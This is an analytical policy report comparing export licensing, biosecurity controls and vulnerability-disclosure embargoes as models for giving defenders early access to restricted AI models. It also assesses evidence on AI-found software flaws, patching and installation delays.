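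Approval can come with conditions, such as a ban on reselling the cameras. In GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, Pentagon officials identified seven licenses where, they said, BIS had dropped conditions the committee had already agreed on. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases, and said those conditions either repeated the exporter's promises or did not apply to the sale. GAO also found that reviewers had trouble getting BIS's reports on foreign buyers. They sometimes recommended denial just to start a formal dispute, because BIS would then have to share more information.

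A license usually lasts four years, and BIS can revoke it without notice. After the cameras arrive, US officials may visit the factory to check whether they are there and how they are being used. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, roughly one for every 17 applications it processed that year. Nearly all of the checks took place after shipment. An inquiry by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that BIS lacked the money to do enough of these checks abroad.

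If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intends to deny a license, it can omit sensitive details from its reasons, but it must say what changes might get the application approved and name an official who can discuss the case. The company has 20 days to respond and, after a final denial, 45 days to appeal. Under the bureau's *Part 756*, the company appeals to the under secretary who runs BIS, asking him to overrule his own staff, and his decision is final.

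### How long it takes and how often BIS approves

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 export license applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to the fiscal 2025 edition of its *Annual Report to Congress*. In fiscal 2023 it processed 37,943 in an average of 38 days. The 2025 average is still within the 90 days in which BIS is supposed to decide a case or send it to the president. BIS notes that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work, but the average had already reached 60 days in 2024.

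Companies describe much longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56% of respondents said their average review took more than 180 days. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, most of them large semiconductor firms, and those with complaints were probably more likely to reply. Many also sell to China, and licenses for China take the longest to review. But sales to allies have slowed too. Chip licenses for countries such as Canada, Japan and the UK took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

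The official average may also understate delays because it leaves out applications that BIS hasn't yet decided, however long they have been waiting. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports that some companies had applications pending for one to two years. The Council represents exporters who want faster approvals, but the waits it reports are compatible with BIS's figures.

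Staffing is part of the explanation. Applications rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023, while the part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. According to a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Commerce Department has since lost about 20% of its staff.

In fiscal 2023, BIS approved 85% of applications, denied 2% and returned 13% without a decision, for example because they were incomplete or the sale needed no license. Without the returned applications, the approval rate is 98%. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that leaving out returns also changes the reported rate for China. Counting returns, BIS approved about 70% of applications for China in fiscal 2022, according to the South China Morning Post. None of these rates measures how strict the system is, because companies have little reason to apply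 for sales they expect BIS to refuse.

The fiscal 2025 report gives no overall approval rate, but it does give figures for the Entity List, which names foreign parties that the government considers a risk. Under President Biden, BIS granted more than 2,100 licenses involving companies on the list. It granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025, though the steps for reviewing an application had hardly changed. A fixed procedure can make officials give reasons and meet deadlines, but it leaves them a lot of freedom to approve or deny an application.

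There is less evidence on whether licensing keeps products away from the wrong users. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) found that licensing officers' actions adequately reduced the risk of improper approvals for China. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show where the products ended up.

### Approving a customer in advance

Most exports never go through this process. American companies exported $8.5 billion of goods under BIS licenses in fiscal 2023, or 0.4% of all US exports. They exported more than twice as much under license exceptions, which let a company ship a controlled product without applying if the sale meets published conditions.

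BIS created the Validated End-User program in 2007 to approve a customer once instead of reviewing each of its purchases. The customer had to show a record of civilian work and agree to inspections by US officials. A committee from several departments examined the customer's compliance plans, who its own customers were, and the technology it expected to need. Once a customer was approved, any American supplier could send specified items to its specified facilities without a license.

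The program was tiny for years. At the end of fiscal 2023 it had 11 approved users in China and one in India, and shipments to them that year were worth $7.7 million, less than a thousandth of the value of licensed exports. It became more important in October 2023, when BIS extended the approvals of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix to cover advanced chipmaking equipment for their Chinese factories.

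Two years later the Bureau of Industry and Security removed both companies' Chinese operations from the program, effective December 31, 2025. Its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) doesn't accuse them of breaking any rule or give another reason for the removal. It estimates that the change would add 1,000 license applications a year. Fortune (2025) reported that the government also revoked the status of a Chinese plant owned by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

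BIS later called the arrangement a loophole and said that licenses let it control the factories' capacity and level of technology. Under the program, officials had judged whether a customer was trustworthy, but they now also wanted to limit what even a trustworthy customer could build in China. The two Korean companies received annual approvals rather than being cut off, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, and Chia-Han Lee of DIGITIMES reported the same for TSMC. A company that has spent billions on a factory now can't be sure it will be approved again the next year.

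### Encryption and the problem of foreign supply

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and longer keys are harder to guess. Until 1996 the State Department licensed most strong encryption as a munition, largely because American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Companies could export products with weak 40-bit keys fairly easily, so Netscape made a web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message protected by the weaker version in eight days, using ordinary workstations and a few larger computers.

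Foreigners could avoid the weaker version because the mathematics was public and companies elsewhere could write their own software. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. American firms were losing sales, while many of the people whose messages the agencies wanted to read could buy strong encryption from foreign companies. In January 2000, after years of lobbying and lawsuits such as Daniel Bernstein's, the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a one-time technical review.

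Today's encryption exception, License Exception ENC, grew out of that change. The seller classifies its product and, for more sensitive products, sends BIS technical details and waits 30 days. An ordinary private buyer has to do almost nothing. Some sales to foreign governments still need a license, and the exception does not cover embargoed countries such as Iran. The exception has probably lasted because officials can see what companies are selling without having to judge millions of private customers.

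In 2015, long after the policy ended, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using export keys left over from the 1990s, which by then were easy to break. American users were vulnerable too.

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) see a similar problem with AI. The day after the June letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it advertised as available across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this a response to the letter. The advertising may have been, but training a model like that takes much longer than a day.

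Their broader point about foreign supply is sound, but frontier models have weaker substitutes than American encryption did. Foreign encryption products could be just as strong as American ones, and by the late 1990s their availability had made much of the encryption control pointless. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, the best open-weight models were still months behind closed ones, so restricting a new AI model can still give defenders a few months.

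### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers, mainly to control who could buy advanced AI chips. The United States and 18 close allies could buy them with few limits. Countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could get almost none. Every other country, including India, Poland and Switzerland, could buy up to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, not counting small orders.

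A company could avoid the cap by qualifying as a new kind of validated end user, which required it to meet detailed security standards and report on its chips. A cloud company based in the top tier also had to keep no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside that tier.

Sorting countries into tiers means officials don't have to judge every buyer, but a buyer's country is a crude measure of risk. Under the rule, a company in Warsaw faced tighter limits than one in Berlin, even if the Warsaw company was more careful.

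In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. In its annual report, BIS calls the rule a "regulatory disaster" that would have "alienated American partners and allies", though the only document it lists for the decision is a press release. Since the rule's main limits never took effect, no one knows whether they would have kept chips out of China. The episode mostly shows how easily a new administration can drop a worldwide ranking before it takes effect.

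Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that some countries will receive less capable versions of the same AI model than others. This system would be closer to Netscape's two browsers than to the Diffusion Rule's caps.

### Chips stay put, but people can share accounts

Officials can count chips. An export license specifies the quantity and value the buyer may have, and an inspector can later check that the chips are still on site. Even so, large numbers can go missing. In March 2026, prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia.

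BIS puts no such quantity limit on licenses for software or technology, which people can copy. Access to a closed model falls in between, because the developer can count every request and cut off an account in seconds. *Chicago Policy Review* contrasts this access with a fighter aircraft, which is largely fixed once delivered.

But a customer can share an account much more easily than a fighter jet. The forum group that used Mythos Preview in April reportedly got in partly through a contractor's access. An inspector can visit the Malaysian factory and see the cameras, whereas a developer sees requests in its logs and has to infer who typed them. Cutting off an account also does not undo what the user has learned. A criminal gang that had used a model to find the login flaw in a hospital's software would still know about the flaw after losing access.

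Delay matters far more for a model than for a thermal camera, which will still work for years if it arrives two months late. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and replaced them in September and again on November 9. If a foreign hospital-software vendor had applied for a license on the first day and waited the 62-day average, it would have started work on August 10, perhaps a month before the next version. After a 180-day review, it would have started on December 6, two versions behind. If attackers could get a comparable model within four months, even the average wait would use up about half of the vendor's head start.

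### What carries over to early access

The procedural rules of export licensing carry over best to early access. A government could tell applicants what to submit, who will review it and when to expect an answer, and could require any department that objects to explain why in writing. The rule that treats a department's failure to respond on time as no objection is especially useful, because it stops one slow office from holding up everyone else. However, BIS faces no similar penalty for its own delays, and applications have waited much longer than the 90-day limit. Early access would need a much shorter deadline and a consequence for missing it.

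Advance approval of customers also fits AI models well. The thermal-camera company's four-year license covers one product, which makes sense because the camera changes slowly. A four-year approval of Fable 5 alone would have been obsolete in three months. It would make more sense to approve the hospital vendor's security team for successive versions, as long as someone checks again when a new model is much more capable. Samsung's experience shows that such an approval is worth less if officials can withdraw it without explanation.

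Existing licenses partly solve the problem of foreign staff. A BIS license to release technology to a company normally also covers its permanent and regular foreign employees, unless a condition excludes them. The letter that let Mythos 5 return in June took a similar approach. Developers therefore don't have to sort individual users by nationality, although temporary contractors remain a problem.

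The appeal process for export licenses would be of little use for early access. A company has 45 days to appeal a denial, BIS only has to decide the appeal within a "reasonable time", and the denial normally stays in effect until then. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted about two weeks, so a similar preview could end before an appeal was decided.

Export licensing also offers little help in deciding who should get access first. BIS decides whether a particular sale is acceptable, so it can approve the Malaysian factory and its competitor on the same day. With early access, two hospital vendors may both be trustworthy while the developer can admit only one. Choosing between them means comparing how many patients each could protect and how quickly each could repair its software, which a licensing officer doesn't have to do.

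## What do limits on dangerous research and on news of software flaws show?

Export licensing deals mostly with products, but people in biology and software security have had to decide who should receive dangerous knowledge first. Biologists tried to set up a system for this in 2011 and gave up within months. Software companies tell selected partners about flaws every month. Both cases are relevant to frontier models because the dangerous thing a model gives its user is usually knowledge, such as where a software flaw is.

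### Who may keep anthrax

The US government restricts about 60 microbes and toxins, which it calls *select agents*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Agriculture Department jointly run the program, and possessing one without registering is a crime.

A university that wants to study anthrax bacteria has to tell the program which agents it will hold, in which rooms, and who will handle them. Inspectors check the laboratory and can return unannounced. Each person who will have access gives fingerprints to the FBI, which looks for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal conviction or suspected links to terrorism. Citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran, can't have access unless they hold a green card. Other foreigners can, so the rule for anthrax is looser than the June 2026 ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The laboratory's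 registration and each person's approval last at most three years.

For the most dangerous agents, the university must also judge whether each person is reliable and keep watching for signs of trouble. The government added this requirement after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, had sent them. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an expert in defending against anthrax, and a list of trusted users would have included him.

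Vetting people doesn't catch careless institutions. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had for years been shipping live anthrax to laboratories that expected dead spores. This could happen without bad intentions among the staff because the laboratory's method of killing spores didn't always work.

Complying with the rules costs money. Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University estimated in 2010 that research on anthrax and Ebola cost two to five times as much per published paper after Congress tightened the law in 2001 and 2002. That comparison can't separate the cost of security from the effect of a sudden rise in funding, which may have gone to less productive projects.

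The program controls materials, but the knowledge is mostly unrestricted. For example, anyone can download the smallpox genome, but only two laboratories in the world may keep the virus.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams with US government funding altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*.

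That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. People with a need to know, such as vaccine developers and health officials watching for dangerous mutations, would get the full methods. The board could not enforce this, but the journals held the papers while officials tried to design a way to share them.

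They never managed it, partly because nobody was an obvious choice to draw up the list. The United States had funded the research, but one of the teams was Dutch. Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam had some of the worst outbreaks and needed to know which mutations to look for, but they were unlikely to welcome a list written in Washington. The list would also have been long, because a laboratory that monitors flu has to tell its technicians which mutations to search for.

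US law made it harder to share the full papers with only selected researchers. Export rules exempt research that its authors publish openly. Once the journals cut the methods, the uncut version might lose that exemption, and sending it to a colleague abroad could require a license. Anyone could also request the government's copies under the Freedom of Information Act. Classifying the papers would have blocked such requests but also shut out most of the researchers who were supposed to use them.

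In February 2012, 22 flu researchers, health officials and others met at the World Health Organization in Geneva. They concluded that no system for restricted sharing could be ready soon, and favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the advisory board reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. One reason was the lack of a sharing system. Another was that the revised papers made clearer that the altered virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, and that the findings could help with monitoring.

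The Netherlands then required Fouchier to get an export license before sending the revised paper to *Science*, under European rules meant to stop the spread of weapons. He applied under protest and received the license in late April. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in Malta the September before he received the license.

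The board's first idea was defensible, but officials had about three months to create a list of recipients, a legal basis and a secure way of sending documents while two journals waited. A developer with a finished model and competitors close behind is under similar time pressure. If the rules for choosing recipients don't exist when the model is finished, the only practical options are likely to be full release or no release.

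### Dual-use research policy in 2026

After the dispute, the United States focused on which experiments it funds. A March 2012 policy required agencies to review the research they funded on 15 agents, and later rules required universities to do some of the reviews. A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025.

The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it, and that order is the basis of US policy in 2026. The order stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning certain work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, in countries such as China and Iran. It also paused this funding elsewhere until the White House science office wrote a new policy. The office missed its 120-day deadline, and the pause continued into 2026. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years,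 but this penalty has little effect on a company that funds its own research.

None of these policies created a way to share risky findings with only some biologists. AI companies' access programs for biologists have since come closer, although they restrict access to a tool rather than a paper.

### Disclosing a flaw before the patch

Suppose a researcher finds the login flaw in the hospital records system. Under *coordinated disclosure*, she tells the vendor privately, gives it time to write a patch, and publishes the details once the patch is out. Her silence in the meantime is an *embargo*. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, typically gives a vendor 90 days. Without a deadline, a vendor could keep the researcher quiet forever and would have little reason to hurry.

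An embargo is much harder to manage when one flaw affects hundreds of companies. Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers that could let one program read another's passwords. Researchers at Project Zero and elsewhere found them independently, and the affected chipmakers learned of them in June 2017. The usual 90-day embargo would have ended by the end of September. Digital Trends reports that Project Zero's parent company extended the deadline twice, first to January 3, 2018, and then to January 9.

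Intel told a small group of customers about a chip flaw before it became public, according to Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba knew in advance. The Department of Homeland Security found out from the news, and the NSA said it hadn't known either. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee who runs a security company, thought it a "near certainty" that Beijing knew about the conversations between Intel and its Chinese partners, because China routinely monitors such communications. Researchers found no evidence that anyone had misused the information.

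Intel said it had planned to brief the US government but ran out of time when the news broke six days early. That implies it had left the briefing until the last week of an embargo of more than six months. The seven companies that answered a House committee had not told either of the two main coordination centers for software flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. According to MeriTalk, Senator John Thune said that only IBM, of the 12 companies the Senate had questioned, reported contacting the government before January 3.

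Because of this omission, the Department of Homeland Security's first guidance linked to an advisory claiming that only a new chip would fully remove the flaws. The department later told people to install patches. A hospital that followed the first version might have priced new computers when it needed a software update. The June 2026 executive order does nearly the opposite, since it can give the government access before every other outside user. Meltdown is a reasonable argument for including civilian cyber officials early, but it does not show that they need a full month of exclusive access.

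Soon after the leak, Microsoft, Google and Amazon could announce that their cloud customers were largely protected, but smaller competitors could not. "Other folks had a six-month head start", said Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of the cloud company Joyent. DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on January 19. Thune and Representative Greg Walden later wrote that late notice to companies that must test patches extensively can significantly increase the risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018). Hospitals must do such testing because a bad update can take patient records offline.

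CyberScoop described the dilemma as telling enough vendors to fix a flaw without telling so many that the news gets out first. This embargo failed without a leak from an insider. According to SecurityWeek, outside experts noticed that operating system makers were preparing patches for what looked like a critical processor flaw. Members of an early-access program for AI models have the same problem. If fifty of them repair the same open-source code at once, anyone who reads the changes can guess what the model found.

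### Microsoft's partners and the SharePoint attacks

The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws in Microsoft's software before the patches are released. Microsoft releases most patches on the second Tuesday of each month, and attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Early details let security companies have their products ready to block attacks that same day, even for customers who have not installed the patch.

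To join, a company must sell security products that protect Microsoft's customers, sign a confidentiality agreement, and not sell hacking tools. According to Microsoft, partners without a legal duty to report flaws to others start with 24 hours' notice. Experienced partners get five days, and a few invited partners help test the guidance. Partners report 10 days after each release on how useful the information was, and 30 days after the release on what protections they built. Partners that do too little can lose their place.

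Trusted partners given early access to information about software flaws have leaked it before. In 2012 Microsoft removed a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech, from its early-access program for breaching its confidentiality agreement. In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking information about flaws in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

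The most serious suspicion of a leak arose in July 2025, when attackers broke into more than 400 organizations through SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. One victim was the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Some partners had received details two weeks before Microsoft released its first patch on July 8, and the attacks began on July 7, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative said "A leak happened here somewhere" in an interview with The Register, which Slashdot quoted. He also pointed out that the attack that began on July 7 got around the patch released the next day.

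The timing suggests a leak, since an attacker can't learn of a flaw from a patch that doesn't exist yet. An attacker who had seen Microsoft's guidance would also have found it easier to get around the fix. But the attackers may have found the flaw themselves, and the patch may have been too narrow. Microsoft's partners also weren't the only people who knew of the flaw, because a researcher had demonstrated it in May at a contest run by Childs's organization. Microsoft investigated and would say only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause".

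Microsoft changed the program anyway. Since 2021, China has required companies to report any flaw they find to a government ministry within 48 hours. Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to partners in countries with such laws, and gave them only a general description of the flaw when the patch came out. Under its current rules, they get that description six hours before the patch.

Microsoft asks whether a partner has a legal duty to report flaws, which is more useful than asking whether the partner is Chinese or honest. Even an honest company can't keep a confidentiality agreement that its own government's law overrides. Applicants now have to disclose any such duty, and asking them takes almost no effort. Still, 13 years passed between the DPTech breach and the time Microsoft limited the whole group, and Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* leaves membership to the company's "sole discretion".

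### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Researchers used Mythos Preview to discover two attacks on encryption methods, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use. By that July, AI companies and the government were discussing more worrying progress in talks that stayed secret for months, according to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026).

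On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

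The statement does not mention a pause in research. But two unnamed sources told Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused such work at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. He also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" in reviews it does not publicize. If he is right, the White House's claim in July that companies alone decide on releases was untrue or soon became so.

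The secrecy is better justified here than in the bird flu case, because defenders can protect themselves without knowing what the flaw is. Replacement standards designed to resist quantum computers already exist, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect those standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA, in its guidance, tells operators of sensitive government systems to remove several older methods without saying that any of them is broken. A bank can follow similar advice without learning anything that would help an attacker.

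Saying so little also caused confusion. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. Anthropic had handled a separate result better a few days earlier. Before publishing a theoretical attack on some of the newer, quantum-resistant methods, it showed the work to the government and a panel of outside cryptographers, so people without a stake in the company could explain that the attack was not practical.

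The NSA is considering going further, according to Geo News, with proposals that include requiring US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and giving the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government should decide "who sees what when" in this field. The proposals could bar some foreign cryptographers from seeing their own work. They would also put American companies under a duty much like the one that makes Microsoft limit its Chinese partners. Because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting American systems, a foreign bank might wonder whether the agency would use its first look for code-breaking or for defense.

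### Trust, numbers and end dates

The select agent program vets both the laboratory and the person because each check catches something that the other misses. Anthropic's Red Team Access does much the same. It makes less sense to approve a company of 100,000 people and let its managers decide who gets access. Neither check would reliably stop an insider like the one the FBI described, so a program also has to monitor for unusual behavior after approval. AI developers can do this more easily than laboratories because they can log every prompt.

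A short list is easier to watch, but it tends to favor large companies. With Meltdown, Intel had sensible reasons for choosing large customers, but its list left out the smaller cloud companies and the agency whose advice everyone else would read. Microsoft partly avoids this problem by giving early notice of flaws to security companies, each of which protects many customers who never see the details.

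The software embargo's most useful feature is its end date, because anyone who wants to extend the embargo has to ask for more time and give a reason. Without a date, the restriction continues until somebody decides to end it. Dates do slip. Project Zero moved its date for Meltdown twice, and flu researchers who announced a 60-day halt to their experiments in January 2012 did not resume for a year.

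The cryptography findings have no announced publication date. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, while federal agencies have until 2035 to finish. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that is even roughly right, secrecy will probably protect the companies' migration for a few months at most, and it can't last until every agency has finished.

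## Does early access for defenders make computer systems safer?

Early access almost certainly makes some systems safer, but nobody has measured how many. A head start protects a hospital only if the vendor of its records system finds a login flaw and writes a patch, and the hospital installs it, before attackers can find the flaw with a comparable model. If the vendor finishes in a week but the hospital takes six months, the hospital has gained little. There is strong evidence that early users find flaws, but much less evidence that patches are installed in time.

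### Finding flaws

According to Anthropic, about 50 partners together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in the first month of Project Glasswing. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, about 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

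Outsiders can't check the partners' numbers. The results for open-source software are better evidence, because six independent security firms did most of the checking. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects by May 22, 2026.

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
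| Of those, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of those, real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, though the model often overrated how serious they were. Anthropic expects nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws to turn out real and serious, assuming the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones.

A harder question is how many of these flaws the same people would have found with public models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offers the most direct comparison. It found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since the code changed between the two versions and Mozilla's engineers may have put in more effort the second time.

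In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, but his short post offers no data. His point about secrecy is stronger. Anthropic sensibly withholds most details until users have installed patches, but this means outsiders have to take the totals on trust.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the models independently. It found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran a 32-step simulated network attack that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed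 a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results suggest that Glasswing's members had a better tool than the public did, but not a far better one. The tests also measured attacks on small networks with no active defenses, and AISI started the models inside the network. A model that is good at attacking networks isn't necessarily as good at helping a vendor repair its code.

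### Writing patches

By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them, or 14%. Across all severities, they had patched 97 of 1,596 flaws, according to Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Schneier found the small number of patches suspicious.

Anthropic gives three explanations. Most reports were still within the usual 90-day deadline, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic's reports were adding to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem". The numbers would soon improve if the first two were the only reasons, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws.

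Anthropic says a serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only bugs that maintainers have already fixed, it is too low, because the harder bugs will still be open.

Companies that own their code and pay people to maintain it did much better at fixing flaws. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws in a single release, and the security firm Palo Alto Networks included more than five times its usual number of patches in one release. Business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Security, a tool that ran on Opus 4.7, which was outside the restricted program. They could repair their own code without waiting for a volunteer. A hospital vendor with ten programmers and a public model might therefore fix more flaws than a volunteer with Mythos Preview and one free evening a week.

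### Installing them

The evidence is weakest for patch installation. Anthropic's public count stops when a maintainer releases a patch, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many systems installed the resulting patches before attackers had a comparable model. Estimates have to rely on data about patching in general.

Organizations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to be using, according to research by the credit-rating company Moody's (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). They probably take longer to patch flaws without a known attack, because those look less urgent, and most flaws found through early access start out in that group. Moody's also warned that more capable AI could make the problem worse (DIGIT, 2026, *Known Cyber Vulnerabilities Remain Exposed for 87 Days, Moody's Finds*).

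The risk of installing patches slowly depends on how soon attackers strike, and two sets of figures seem to conflict. The security company CrowdSec collects attack reports from 500,000 servers. In its *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), 36% of 332 exploited flaws came under attack within a day of publication, and 85% within 30 days. But *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) examined 1,656 flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and found a median of 272 days between a flaw's publication and its entry in the catalogue. Only 12.9% entered the catalogue on or before the day of publication.

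Much of the difference comes from what each measured. CrowdSec records the first attack its servers see, and its sample covers late 2024 to mid-2026. Heaton uses the date officials listed a flaw, which can be long after the first attack, and the catalogue includes many old flaws that officials added when they started it in 2021. CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasize speed, but its figures are the better guide to how quickly attackers move now. If a hospital takes 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers want to use, the attacks will usually start first.

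However, attacks concentrate on a small subset of flaws, according to *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, an analysis by Microsoft researchers (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026). Heaton compared the catalogue with 248,176 public vulnerability records, which implies that officials have confirmed attacks on fewer than 1% of known flaws. At that rate, attackers would have used fewer than 100 of the first 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing found. The true share is probably higher, because these flaws are serious and sit in important software, and AI may let attackers exploit flaws that used to take too much work. Even so, the number of flaws a program finds is a poor measure of how many break-ins it prevents.

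Early access can also help without vendors having to write patches or customers having to install them. At one Glasswing bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account. This is a single case, and Anthropic chose it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers patched two flaws, called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. Researchers with access to restricted models had reported the danger ten weeks earlier.

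A PHP developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't agree on a fix. Earlier in 2026, the foundation helped scan PHP with Claude Mythos, but it doesn't say whether that scan flagged the flaw.

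*How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif began an audit on July 30 through Patch the Planet, a program that gives open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted cyber models. On August 11, Calif reported a way to take over servers, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Fixing it then became the foundation's top priority. AI-assisted research seems to have helped mainly by proving that a known weakness was dangerous, which ended two years of hesitation.

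The patch still took 71 days, and people eventually worked weekends and through the night. Meanwhile, the maintainers tried to get the fix to the largest web hosts first, which could protect huge numbers of sites before the public announcement.

Information about the PHP flaws leaked before the patches were released. Amazon later found that someone had tried the attack on one of its decoy servers on October 17, according to a statement quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on October 20, a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' identification numbers and affected versions.

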